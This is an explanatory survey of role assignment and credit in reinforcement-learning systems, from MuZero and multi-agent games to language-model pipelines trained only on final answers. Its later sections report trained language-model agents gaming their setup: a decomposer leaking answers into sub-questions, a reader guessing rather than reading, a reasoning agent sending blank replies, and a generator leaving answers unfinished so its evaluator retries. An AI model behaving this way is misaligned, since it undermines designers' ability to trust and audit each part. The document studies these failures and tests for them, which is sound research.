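The departure in the first row was deliberate, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the defining feature of MuZero. The failure in the last row is a side effect of the training data. The policy determines which actions appear in the recorded games, so it affects what the model learns even though no reward trains the model to be optimistic. Preventing optimistic bias in a model therefore doesn't ensure that it can evaluate alternatives to the agent's current behaviour.

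He and colleagues speculate that the model may mainly help MuZero represent values and policies, rather than discover better plans. If so, this is substitution, because the part called a world model is working as extra layers of the value function and policy. Their experiments are consistent with this but do not test it directly.

A later version, EfficientZero, gives the model more feedback by penalizing the squared difference between the predicted next hidden state and the one computed from the next real observation (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). When data are scarce, He and colleagues expect such richer feedback to help, but they did not test this. The penalty would not make the hidden states readable, because both states are written in the same learned encoding.

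Anyone who wants to use a model for planning should test it on actions they choose themselves, including ones the agent avoids, because the agent's own records contain too few of those. If they also need to know whether the hidden state represents something specific, such as the position of a ball, interchange interventions can help.

### Opaque parts with fixed connections

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, doubts that using a learning algorithm people fully understand would be enough to make an agent's parts trustworthy. The algorithms that train large language models are fairly simple, but the networks they produce are extremely complicated. Wyeth also cites a theorem by Shane Legg, which says that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. Wyeth therefore expects a short algorithm for intelligence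 to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise, but describes this as "intuitive speculation".

One commenter supports the conclusion with a simpler argument, that an intelligent system has to store facts such as "tires are usually black" somewhere. If programmers write them all into the source code, the code becomes impossibly complicated, and if the system learns them, the complexity ends up in what it has learned. Another commenter thinks that systems with a transparent structure are possible, but notes that even very simple systems can behave unpredictably.

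A third reply is that understanding a design can at least rule out particular failures. For example, an agent with suitable limits on its probabilities cannot be led to act on a promise of an astronomical reward that is almost certainly false. The same commenter adds that a safe system would have to avoid every failure, not just the ones its designers understand.

Wyeth's argument applies to the inside of a learned part, but less to the connections between parts. Training cannot change a fixed plan, so a tester always knows what information each part receives and where its output goes. Some outputs also keep a fixed meaning. For example, MuZero's predicted reward stays in the game's units because training compares it with the real reward. Its hidden state has a fixed place in the architecture but no fixed meaning.

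Fixed connections stop training from tangling an agent's parts together, but the inside of each part can still become tangled. In the comments on *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a programmer who had spent five years reading the source code of the MySQL database argued that working software need not have clear modules, because optimisation reuses whatever is convenient. The programmer pointed to a function with more than 1,500 lines and hundreds of variables. Another commenter replied that notes in the function divide it into five phases, so people still find modules useful for understanding it.

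A part can also be easy to read and still do the wrong job. Part B of the fuel calculator contains a single number, and when that number is 0.14 instead of 0.07, B does not convert kilometres to litres. Conversely, a reward predictor with millions of unreadable parameters may do its job well, and a tester can check this by comparing its predictions with real rewards. Being unable to read a part matters most when testers cannot make such a comparison, for example when a critic has to judge situations too dangerous to stage.

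## Checking role assignment in teams of reinforcement-learning agents

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, the parts of the system are whole agents. Each agent sees its own surroundings and chooses its own actions, but all receive the same reward, based on what the team achieves. An agent can therefore be rewarded for a teammate's work.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in small maze games for two agents. In one game, Fetch, the team earns 3 points when an agent picks up an item and 5 when it brings the item back. Each agent sees only four squares ahead and two to either side. If one agent delivers an item while the other turns in circles out of sight, both receive the 5 points, and training makes the second agent more likely to turn in circles. Such misplaced credit can average out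 over many games, but the problem gets worse in larger teams, where most of an agent's reward comes from other agents' work.

### How an agent learns to do nothing

With a shared reward, an agent can also learn to do less. Suppose a football team is trained on the number of goals it scores. One player scores with 30 per cent of shots and another with 10 per cent. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing to the stronger one, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. The weaker player learns not to shoot, so it gets no practice and never improves. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem. They saw it when a single learner controlled both agents. After one agent learned something useful, the other's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team's reward.

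Value decomposition gives each agent its own network, which estimates a value from what that agent has seen. Training adds the two agents' values and compares the sum with the team's reward. Russell and Zimdars also added values, but each of their parts had its own reward, whereas these networks have to learn how to divide a single one. In the Fetch task, each agent's value rose shortly before that agent's deliveries. Across seven tasks, teams trained this way did much better than independent agents or a single learner controlling both agents.

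The same total value can be divided between the two agents' networks in more than one way. If one network's values are all 5 too high and the other's are all 5 too low, the sum is still correct and both agents still choose the same actions. The size of an agent's value is therefore poor evidence of how much that agent contributes.

Even with value decomposition, one agent became lazy when the Fetch maze had only one corridor, unless the two agents shared their network's parameters. Agents with the same policy act alike in the same situation, so one cannot learn to work while the other learns to wait. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier research on lazy agents mostly concerned agents that act at the same time, whereas their language models take turns.

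### Roles that a designer assigns and roles that emerge

In Checkers, another of Sunehag and colleagues' games, the reward determines each agent's role. An apple adds 10 points if the first agent eats it and 1 if the second does, while a lemon subtracts 10 or 1 in the same way. Lemons block the way to the apples, so the second agent should clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first. For one lemon and one apple, this earns 10 − 1 = 9 points. If the agents swap jobs, they earn 1 − 10 = −9, and this lower reward gives training a signal to correct the swap.

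Many teams have no such asymmetry, and researchers let training decide who does what. People name these emergent roles only after watching the trained team. *ExRole* (2026), which groups language-model agents' past behaviour into roles, describes the names as interpretations of the groups rather than training labels. Because nobody planned these roles, they cannot conflict with a plan, but their names can be wrong and people may rely on them.

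ROMA, a method that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) present in *ROMA*, represents a role as three numbers. One network produces them from what the agent currently sees, and another turns them into the agent's policy, so an agent can change roles during a game. Training minimises

error in the team's value + 0.0001 × identifiability loss + 0.01 × specialisation loss.

The identifiability loss is low when an agent's past behaviour reveals its role. Minimising it also discourages roles from changing at every step. The specialisation loss compares pairs of agents and is low when two agents either have similar roles or behave differently. But it also penalises differences in behaviour, so that the team does not end up with a separate role for every agent.

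The researchers tested ROMA on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In one battle, the team has a Medivac, which heals, and nine soldiers of two types. The Medivac's role separated from the others first, and the team began to win. Without the two extra loss terms, the team never won this battle. After training, the learned measure of dissimilarity averaged about 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type. Some of that difference comes from unit type itself, since a Medivac behaves unlike a soldier whatever its role.

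None of the three terms refers to healing or attacking. Flipping the sign of all three role numbers and adjusting the networks that use them would leave the total unchanged. ROMA therefore rewards roles that an observer can tell apart, but it cannot make a role match a label someone has in mind.

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines roles more firmly by restricting which actions an agent can take. It first trains a model to predict how each action changes the agent's observations and the reward, then groups actions with similar effects. In one battle, attacks on two types of enemy fell into separate groups. Each group becomes a role, and a selector assigns every agent a role for a fixed number of steps, during which the agent can use only that role's actions.

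RODE did best on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps, including all nine of the harder ones. With random groups of actions, it did no better than QMIX, an existing method without roles, so grouping actions by effect seems to matter. Each role restricts an agent to one group of actions, so an agent with a "retreat" role cannot attack if its group excludes attacks. But the role selector learns from the team's reward, so nothing ensures that it gives that role to the injured unit the designer wanted to protect.

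### Sharing parameters

Parameter sharing trains one network on the experience of several agents. This saves time and prevents some cases where an agent learns to contribute little, but it also pushes agents towards the same behaviour. A common remedy is to add each agent's identity number to the network's input.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) compared these options with a method that shares parameters only within groups of similar agents. The table gives the total reward (higher is better) in three of the paper's tasks. In the first, 30 agents must each reach a landmark of their own colour but cannot see that colour.

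| Task | No sharing | Sharing within groups | Full sharing with identity | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in five colours | −401 | −372 | −547 | −1,438 |
| Warehouse with eight robots of two types | 0.28 | 20.88 | 10.35 | 0.55 |
| StarCraft battle with a Medivac | 72 | 179 | 168 | 129 |

When the agents in the landmark task all shared one network and had no identity numbers, they could only head for a compromise position between the landmarks. Giving each agent an identity number helped, but learning one agent's job still interfered with learning another's, and a larger network did not solve this. Separate networks failed in the warehouse task, where rewards are rare and sharing a network lets robots learn from each other's successes.

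To form the groups, Christianos and colleagues let the agents act at random before training them. They fit a model to predict each agent's observations and rewards, then group agents for which the model makes predictions in similar ways. The groups matched the known types in every test. But two identical robots with the same reward will end up in one group, even if the designer wants one to scout and the other to carry. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to future work.

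The advantage of selective sharing over full sharing also varies. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found selective sharing better on one StarCraft map but equal or worse on three others, including the Medivac battle in the table.

Agents that share a network can still have different roles if they observe different things. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, found that the benefit of separate policies disappeared as agents' observations became richer. A tester therefore has to examine the agents' behaviour to identify their roles, because the number of roles can differ from the number of networks.

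### When the reward requires different roles but not particular ones

Amir and colleagues also work out when a team needs a division of labour. Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. Each task's score is the larger of the two efforts, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, both tasks score 1 and the team earns 1. If the agents must behave identically, the best they can do is split their effort equally, which earns 0.5. But if a task's score is the average of the two efforts, both arrangements earn 0.5, so specialising brings no benefit.

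More generally, they prove that specialising cannot help if spreading effort evenly across agents never lowers a task's score. Their reward functions treat all agents alike, so even when the reward requires one agent on each task, it does not change if the two agents swap tasks.

### Measuring differences between agents

One measure of role difference is behavioural distance, which compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same situation. *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) introduces a measure of the same name, SND, which averages this distance over all pairs of agents. Mutual information measures how much knowing which agent acted helps predict the action, and a monitor can estimate it while a team runs. An agent's counterfactual contribution is the team's score minus the score it would have had if that agent had done nothing. Calculating this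 usually requires a simulator or detailed knowledge of the environment.

Suppose a warehouse has two identical robots called Picker and Packer. On each turn, the team completes an order if one robot picks while the other packs. Picker should pick 90 per cent of the time and pack otherwise, and Packer should do the reverse. The team then completes an order on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of turns. The table compares this team with three others. Distance here is the share of one robot's choices that would have to change to match the other's.

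| Team | Orders per turn | Distance | Mutual information (bits) | Contribution of each robot | Turns spent on named job (Picker, Packer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does its own job | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 90%, 90% |
| Jobs swapped | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 10%, 10% |
| Both choose at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50%, 50% |
| Picker does its job, Packer always waits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90%, 0% |

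Only the last column shows the swap. The other measures do not use the robots' names, so they cannot show which robot has which job. The swap does no harm until someone replaces Packer with a new robot that does pack. Both robots then pack most of the time, and the team completes an order on only 18% of turns.

The last row shows that the most diverse team can also be the worst. Its contribution scores are also misleading. Picker does its job but scores 0, because removing it makes no difference when no one packs. A low score may therefore be due to a teammate's failure.

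*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports a similar case in the cooking game Overcooked. One agent used about 69 per cent of its choices to load onions and also did all the later steps, while the other waited about 72 per cent of the time. The same training method produced a useful division of labour in Cleanup, a seven-agent game. Three agents collected 57 to 60 apples each, three collected none and cleaned instead, and one hardly moved. A diversity score alone would not distinguish the idle cook from the cleaners, so a tester has to check what each agent accomplishes.

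SND also depends on how many agents do each job. Bettini and colleagues trained teams in which half the agents had to reach one goal and half another. SND was 1.49 with two agents and 0.81 with eight, even though the number of goals was the same. In another experiment, four agents had between one and four different goals. All the teams reached the same reward, but SND fell almost to zero when all four agents had the same goal. This behaviour suits measuring redundancy, which is part of SND's purpose, but it makes a fixed SND threshold meaningless as a test of role fidelity.

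Differences between agents' policies can be valuable even when they don't affect the normal score. In one of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, two robots carried an unevenly loaded bar through a gap. Robots with a shared policy and robots with separate ones both earned the maximum reward, but those with separate policies coped better when the researchers added noise to their observations.

More recent work relies even less on agents having fixed identities. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents should change behaviour in response to events, as when searchers spread out after one of them loses power. They give an example in which SND measures no difference between the agents even though their policies are diverse throughout. Their alternative measures the diversity of the behaviours in use,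 regardless of which agent uses them. This makes sense when any agent may take any job, but it cannot detect when two agents have swapped jobs. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the target for SND during training according to the team's score, because the best amount of diversity depends on the task. This helps to set how different the agents should be, but does not help to decide which agent should do which job.

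Swapping two agents' policies can show whether they have specialised, if their positions in the system differ. *MAS-OPD* (2026) reports that a language-model team lost much of its accuracy when its trained Coder and Tester swapped policies. In the warehouse, the same swap would change nothing, because the robots' positions are identical. A drop in score shows only that the policies differ in ways that affect the score, so the evaluator must also check what each agent does.

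### Messages that carry information but have no effect

Agents that exchange messages need a further check, because a message can describe its sender's plans accurately without affecting the receiver. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) use "positive signalling" when a message describes its sender's plans and "positive listening" when it affects the receiver.

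Researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chooses an action and a table gives both agents' rewards. The table changed every round, and both agents could see it. Before acting, the agents could send each other messages without any penalty. One agent appeared to learn to announce its next action. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

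They then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original messages could not have helped either agent, yet speaker consistency in games with two actions was 0.198, compared with 0.202 for normal messages. It fell to 0.028 when each agent used separate networks for messages and actions. In the original design, both outputs used the same internal layers, which had learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so the messages reflected the action as a side effect.

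To test whether the receiver was listening, Lowe and colleagues changed the message while keeping the rest of the receiver's input the same, and measured how the probabilities of its actions changed. The message had almost no effect in 89 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of the games with eight actions per agent. The receiver had little reason to listen, because it could already predict the other agent's action about as well from the reward table.

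Simpler tests of listening can mislead. Lowe and colleagues warn that replacing messages with zeros may lower the score only because the network has never seen such an input. Comparing messages with the receiver's actions across many games can miss real listening. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always chooses the best reply. If the best reply to "I will choose 1" is equally often 1 or 2, depending on the payoff table, the message and the reply will look unrelated across games. The tester has to vary the message within the same game to see the effect.

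## Checking language-model pipelines trained on the final answer

When the parts of a pipeline are language models, their messages are ordinary text, and a tester can often spot a problem by reading a few of them. It takes more work to find out how often the problem occurs and whether training caused it. Three of the studies introduced earlier did this for pipelines that learned mainly or only from whether the final answer was right. (Agents can also leave their roles during a run, without any training, but that needs different tests.)

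### A reader that stops reading and a decomposer that answers

Cao and colleagues' first pipeline answers yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. One model turns the question into a search query, a fixed keyword search returns a passage, and a reader answers from it. In the second pipeline, a decomposer writes two to four sub-questions for a solver. The sub-questions should refer to earlier answers by number, as in "What is the population of #1?"

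Each pipeline had three training runs with a reward for the final answer alone and three with an added penalty called Role Anchor. The test sets had 176 questions for the reader and 200 for the decomposer. The table gives the averages near the end of training.

| Pipeline | Measurement | Reward only (%) | With Role Anchor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Correct answers | 44.7 | 38.0 |
| Reader | Follows a passage rewritten to imply the opposite answer | 58.9 | 86.9 |
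| Reader | Correct answers when given an unrelated passage | 18.7 | 3.0 |
| Decomposer | Correct answers | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| Decomposer | Sub-questions that contain the answer | 59.6 | 14.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, the reader followed 86 per cent of the rewritten passages, and 14 per cent of the sub-questions contained the answer. The systems with Role Anchor therefore drifted little from these figures, while the others drifted far.

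One test question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the rewritten passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, so the reader should now answer no. A reader that ignored the passages would give the new answer 50.6 per cent of the time. If the trained reader did no better than that when it was not following the passage, then by the earlier calculation for rewritten passages, it followed them for only about 17 per cent of the questions.

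Cao and colleagues conclude that the reader had learned to answer from memory, but it may partly have learned to guess. It is prompted to say when the passages do not support an answer, but it earns no reward for doing so, whereas a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. Such refusals probably explain why both systems answered fewer than half of these questions correctly. With an unrelated passage, a reader that guessed on 37 per cent of the questions and declined the rest would also score about 18.7 per cent. Guessing and answering from memory both replace reading the passages, but they would fail on different questions.

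The decomposer's leaks are easier to see. One question asks which other county borders Imperial's county. The decomposer should have asked where Imperial is and then referred to the answer as "#1". Instead, it found the county in the passages and wrote "Which counties are located near Pecos County, Texas?" Cao and colleagues treat this as a leak, although the solver still has to find the neighbouring county. Some of the 59.6 per cent may be partial takeovers, in which the decomposer did one of the solver's steps and left it the last one.

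### How Role Anchor works

Role Anchor uses the role prompt itself to measure the role. At each point in a message, the model gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be parts of words.) The method calculates the probabilities once with the role prompt and once with a neutral prompt that leaves out the role's special instructions. The effect of the role on a word v is

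u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt).

A positive u means that the role prompt makes the word more likely. The method calculates u for the five most likely words and subtracts their average. It then does the same with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the squared difference between the two sets of scores, averaged over the words and over all positions in the text. Training maximises

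reward − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and only two continuations are possible, "#1" and "Nepal", the second of which leaks an answer. Before training, each has a probability of 0.5 under the neutral prompt, while under the role prompt "#1" has 0.9 and "Nepal" has 0.1. The scores are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for "#1" and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for "Nepal". Subtracting their average leaves 1.10 and −1.10.

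| Model | Chance of "Nepal", neutral prompt | Chance of "Nepal", role prompt | Scores after subtracting the average | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.10, −1.10 | 0 |
| The role prompt has lost its effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0, 0 | 1.21 |
| Leaking has risen under both prompts | 0.89 | 0.47 | 1.10, −1.10 | 0 |

The last row shows a gap in the method. Role Anchor preserves the difference that the role prompt makes, but it doesn't restrict changes that affect behaviour equally under both prompts. Cao and colleagues intend this, because the model has to be able to improve at its task. However, a decomposer could also come to leak much more often under both prompts without being penalised. That didn't happen in their experiments, where leaking stayed at 14.3 per cent, but a designer who uses the method still needs a separate test for leaks.

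The method also depends on the role prompt having worked before training. When Cao and colleagues checked the original models, the reader followed 65.9 per cent of rewritten passages with the role prompt and 58.0 per cent with the neutral one, a difference of about 14 questions. The decomposer leaked in 13.0 per cent of sub-questions with the role prompt and 21.0 per cent without it. The check on the reader is incomplete because it used the original model, while the frozen copy used in training was a later version that had already learned from worked examples.

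The choice of neutral prompt determines what the penalty preserves. The decomposer's neutral prompt still includes the instruction to write numbered sub-questions. The role prompt adds an example and a warning not to write answers from the passages, so Role Anchor mainly preserves the effect of those two additions.

Role Anchor requires access to the model's probabilities and parameters, so it cannot be used with models available only through an online interface. It also does not suit keyword search, which has no such probabilities, or systems in which training rewrites the prompts.

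### How much of the gain came from leaking

The decomposer pipeline gained 31.0 percentage points from training without the penalty, and 5.7 points with it. Judging by these averages, the penalty removed about 82 per cent of the gain (1 − 5.7/31.0). Cao and colleagues report 86 per cent, plus or minus 19, apparently because they averaged the shares calculated for each training run. With only three runs, the wide spread matters more than the difference between 82 and 86.

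Cao and colleagues take this figure as the share of the gain that depended on the decomposer doing the solver's job. Leaking probably accounted for much of the gain, but the penalty may also have blocked legitimate learning. When they varied λ, leaking fell almost steadily as the penalty got stronger, but accuracy was lowest at intermediate strengths and recovered to 35 per cent at the strongest. If the penalty had lowered accuracy only by reducing leaks, the weaker penalties, which allowed more leaking, should have given higher accuracy than the strongest one. They suggest that a strong penalty forces the decomposer to find a proper strategy. Using the 35 per cent accuracy instead of 29.7 would reduce the lost share of the gain to about 65 per cent.

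With the weakest penalty, the share of rewritten passages that the reader followed rose from 75 to 90 per cent, and accuracy rose from 34 to 41 per cent. But the system without a penalty, which scored 34 per cent here, scored 44.7 per cent in the main comparison, and this unexplained difference is larger than the improvement.

Cao and colleagues' analysis of the decomposer's parameters adds little support for their conclusion that the penalty blocks drift in particular and not learning in general. They averaged the changes in the parameters while the decomposer was drifting fastest, and called the result the drift direction. Training without the penalty moved the parameters along this direction (0.50 on their measure), and training with it did not (−0.06). But they defined the direction from the runs without the penalty, so those runs were bound to match it, and almost any unrelated change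 to so many parameters would score near zero.

The models are also small and date from 2024. With a stronger solver, training would push the decomposer less toward leaking, so the size of the effect may be very different in a pipeline with more capable parts.

### A reasoning agent that fades during training

In ReMA, the planner took over while the reasoning agent sent blank or copied replies. Blank replies are easy to spot, but a long reply can also contribute nothing, so Zhang and colleagues measured how much each message affected the next. They blocked the model's attention (how it draws on earlier text) to every word of one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. If the model was not using the blocked message, its predictions would change almost not at all.

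During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Zhang and colleagues then changed the prompts, telling the planner not to focus on calculating the final answer and the reasoning agent never to give a blank reply. This narrowed but did not close the gap. The table lists the two scores given earlier with those for these and other systems. All the scores are for a model with 7 billion parameters on the same 500 problems.

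| System | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 75.0 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| The same, with stricter prompts | 75.6 |
| Two agents, trained with the repaired method | 78.4 |
| One agent, trained alone | 75.5 |

The stricter prompts reveal a weakness in the original planner prompt, which included instructions to give clear steps and reflect honestly on intermediate results, but none to leave the calculation to the planner's partner. Some of the takeover was therefore consistent with the planner's role as written, though not as the designers intended it.

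The influence measure is good at detecting idling but is little help in detecting takeover. A reasoning agent would score high if it started giving the orders, or if its mistakes misled the planner. A useful reply could score low if the planner would have written much the same thing without it, so a tester who finds low influence should read the messages before deciding that a part is idle.

### A bias towards short conversations

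Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the training method averages over the turns in each conversation. Each turn in a conversation with T turns therefore has a weight of 1/T.

Suppose the reasoning agent can either send a blank reply, leaving the planner to finish the problem in a 2-turn conversation, or do some real work, which leads to a 4-turn conversation. Both conversations end in the right answer and earn the same reward. But the blank reply gets a weight of 1/2 and the useful reply a weight of 1/4, so training strengthens the blank reply twice as much, other things being equal. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than the others.

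Zhang and colleagues say that the bias also favours short conversations when both answers are wrong. But their formula gives the shorter conversation a larger weight, so training discourages it more. The averaging should therefore encourage blank replies mainly on problems where the planner often succeeds without help. It is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the idling, and removing it only partly solved the problem.

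Their repaired method removes the averaging and makes two other changes. It rewards messages for influencing the next message, averaging this influence over similar messages from different conversations so that the result depends less on wording. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns a reward if the final answer is right and hiding the earlier replies makes the model more confident in it. (The printed formula for influence subtracts in the wrong order and would reward messages for having less of it, so anyone reusing the method should check the sign.)

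Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the repaired system averaged 58.4 per cent, compared with 52.0 for ReMA and 55.1 for the single agent. All three changes seem to help. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, the system scored 52.3 per cent with all three, 47.9 with the averaging put back, 45.3 without the influence reward and 50.6 without restarts.

The reasoning agent's measured influence also rose, but this is weak evidence that the role mismatch was fixed, because the method rewards influence directly. The transcripts are more informative. On the "ellipse" problem, the repaired planner asked how many letters there were and which were repeated, and the reasoning agent found both repeated letters and calculated 1,260. Each agent did its own job here, but this is a single example that the researchers chose.

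### What 36 training runs taught each role

Zeng and colleagues studied a wider range of systems. They trained three workflows on either mathematics or code, using models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The roles either shared one policy or had separate ones, giving 36 combinations in total. In the first workflow, a generator answers and an evaluator can send the answer back. In the second, three voters answer and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers. In the third, an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesizer gives the final answer. They trained each combination only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

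The evaluator's verdicts confirm that it learned mainly to catch unfinished answers. With separate policies and 1.7 billion parameters, it accepted 73 of the 756 wrong answers that were cut off by the length limit, but rejected only 2 of the 99 wrong answers that were complete. The table compares its first verdicts with those of the untrained evaluator and also includes results for the largest model.

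| First verdict (%) | 1.7B, untrained | 1.7B, trained | 4B, untrained | 4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects unfinished wrong answers | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Rejects finished wrong answers | 2 | 2 | 67 | 9 |
| Accepts finished correct answers | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator could not spot finished wrong answers even before training, so its mismatch is not a case of drift. Training taught it a narrower skill it had lacked. The larger evaluator looks more like a case of drift, since it caught two-thirds of the finished wrong answers at first and accepted nearly every complete answer by the end. But the 9 per cent is 1 answer out of 11, and those 11 may have been unusually hard to recognise as wrong.

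Few of the finished answers were wrong because the generator had changed too. In the 1.7-billion-parameter system, the share of first attempts that hit the length limit rose from 3 to 54 per cent, while the accuracy of the finished ones rose from 28 to 85 per cent. The generator had learned to finish mainly when it was likely to be right. Zeng and colleagues call this a joint strategy, and it works well. It is also a partial takeover, because the generator now does much of the sorting that the designer assigned to the evaluator, by leaving answers unfinished when they are less likely to be right.

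This division of labour would confuse anyone who tested the generator alone. In the largest system, first-attempt accuracy fell from 58 to 40 per cent between two checkpoints, while the whole system's accuracy rose from 64 to 75 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues kept the trained generator but replaced the evaluator with fixed rules to find out what the evaluator contributed. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

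| Who decides whether to try again | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained evaluator | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| Retry if cut off, with no evaluator | 34.3 | 60.4 | 74.9 |
| Always reject, but keep the evaluator's comments | 38.3 | 58.3 | 75.6 |
| Always accept the first attempt | 9.6 | 38.7 | 40.0 |

An evaluator that rejects everything does about as well as the trained one at every size. The trained evaluator's verdicts mainly reduce how much text the system generates. The 1.7-billion-parameter system produced about 7,500 tokens per problem with them and 8,800 when everything was rejected. At the smallest size, the evaluator's comments also mattered. The system corrected 408 wrong first attempts, and in 344 of these the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did.

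At 1.7 billion parameters, the aggregator came close to taking a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins, and its accuracy was within half a percentage point of a vote's. When one voter was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, it chose the right answer in 4 of 21 cases, compared with 16 of 56 before training. This is a mismatch only if the designer wanted the aggregator to weigh the voters' reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, it beat the vote by 3.1 percentage points, so it was probably doing more than counting answers.

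In the smallest code-writing system with separate policies, the workers and the synthesizer came to depend on each other. The workers stopped adding the mark that closes a block of code, and the synthesizer added it to the final answer, so the reward never penalised the omission. A grader marked the workers' own programs as wrong, and a replacement synthesizer that copied them unchanged would have failed.

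### Whether the parts share a policy

The choice between shared and separate policies affects how well each part learns its role. In the voting workflow at 1.7 billion parameters, the aggregator makes one call in four, but Zeng and colleagues found that it contributed 76 to 90 per cent of the training signal under a shared policy. The method averages over the words of each message, so a word in the aggregator's short replies counts for much more than one in a voter's long solution, and the voters learned slowly as a result.

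Separate policies learned faster but could become unstable. The same workflow reached 50.9 per cent and then fell to 40.7, mostly because the voters got worse. The voters' shared policy took three update steps for every one the aggregator took. Combining those three steps into one delayed the decline, and the run ended above the earlier peak.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a single model alone and then put copies of it into every role. In the voting and worker systems, these copies did as well as the jointly trained parts or better. Only the evaluator workflow with separate policies beat the copies, except on code at the largest size. An improvement after joint training is therefore poor evidence that the parts have specialized. Running this comparison first is useful because it may show that the pipeline needs no joint training.

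### Does drift matter if accuracy rises?

A user who only wants correct answers might reasonably prefer the decomposer that leaks, since nobody has to keep the designer's original roles. ReMA is an easier case because its score fell slightly, so there was no gain to defend.

Cao and colleagues reply that a good score is not enough if someone later updates the documents, replaces the solver with a cheaper one or audits the sub-questions.

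Their experiments best support the point about documents, because a rewritten passage imitates an update. The faithful reader loses 6.7 points on ordinary questions and gains 28.0 on questions whose documents have changed. If c is the share of changed questions, the two readers perform equally well when 6.7 × (1 − c) = 28.0 × c, so the faithful reader is the better choice once c exceeds roughly 0.19. In practice the share would probably have to be higher, because the test gave the reader the right passage, whereas the keyword search sometimes misses it.

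Cao and colleagues did not test the other two points by replacing the solver or asking people to audit the messages. A decomposer that leaks the answer might even work better with a new solver than a faithful decomposer would, since any solver can copy the answer. The stronger argument against leaking is that running the solver may be wasteful. If the decomposer can find the answer itself, the designer should compare the pipeline with the decomposer answering alone, and remove the solver if it adds nothing. Cao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

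The evaluator that checks for unfinished answers is useful when the length limit is tight. When Zeng and colleagues tripled the limit for a single trained model of the largest size, only 1 per cent of its answers reached it, and the model solved 76.3 per cent of the problems, slightly more than the generator and evaluator together. With the longer limit, an evaluator that had learned only to detect unfinished answers would find almost none, and would probably accept finished answers that were wrong.

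Drift that raises accuracy is therefore harmless if the system's documents, partners and limits will stay the same and nobody relies on its messages. A designer who expects any of this to change should test the affected role and decide how much accuracy to give up to preserve it.

### Giving each part its own reward

One way to prevent drift is to reward each part separately. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a learned scoring function for each part. To train the decomposer's function, for example, the method would sample two sets of sub-questions for the same question and run the rest of the pipeline several times on each. It would then train the function to rate the set with the higher average final score above the other. The method improves each part against its own function, and updates the functions as the system changes. Across five systems, including ones for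 product recommendation and medical analysis, it beat existing methods by an average of 11.92 per cent.

These rewards are separate, but they do not describe the parts' roles. Suppose the solver gets the right answer 30 per cent of the time from proper sub-questions and 90 per cent of the time from sub-questions that contain the answer. The method would label the second set as better and teach the decomposer to put the answer in its sub-questions. Cao and colleagues make the same general criticism of methods that optimise pipelines for a final score.

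The mathematical guarantee has the same limitation. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method reaches a point where changing any single part would not improve the score. All four fuel calculators are at such a point. If A sends half the kilometres and B has doubled its rate, correcting only one makes the answer wrong.

A reward for a role has to score something that the role requires, such as sub-questions without answers in them, and this can conflict with the final score. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, analyse how many examples a team needs to learn. If its subtasks are independent, the hardest one determines the number, but if each depends on earlier ones, their difficulties add up. A designer can reward the parts as if they were independent when they are not, which makes learning faster but trains them towards a different goal.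 Su and Wu calculate how large this difference can be before the advantage disappears. The difference would probably be large for the decomposer, since keeping to its role reduced accuracy so much.

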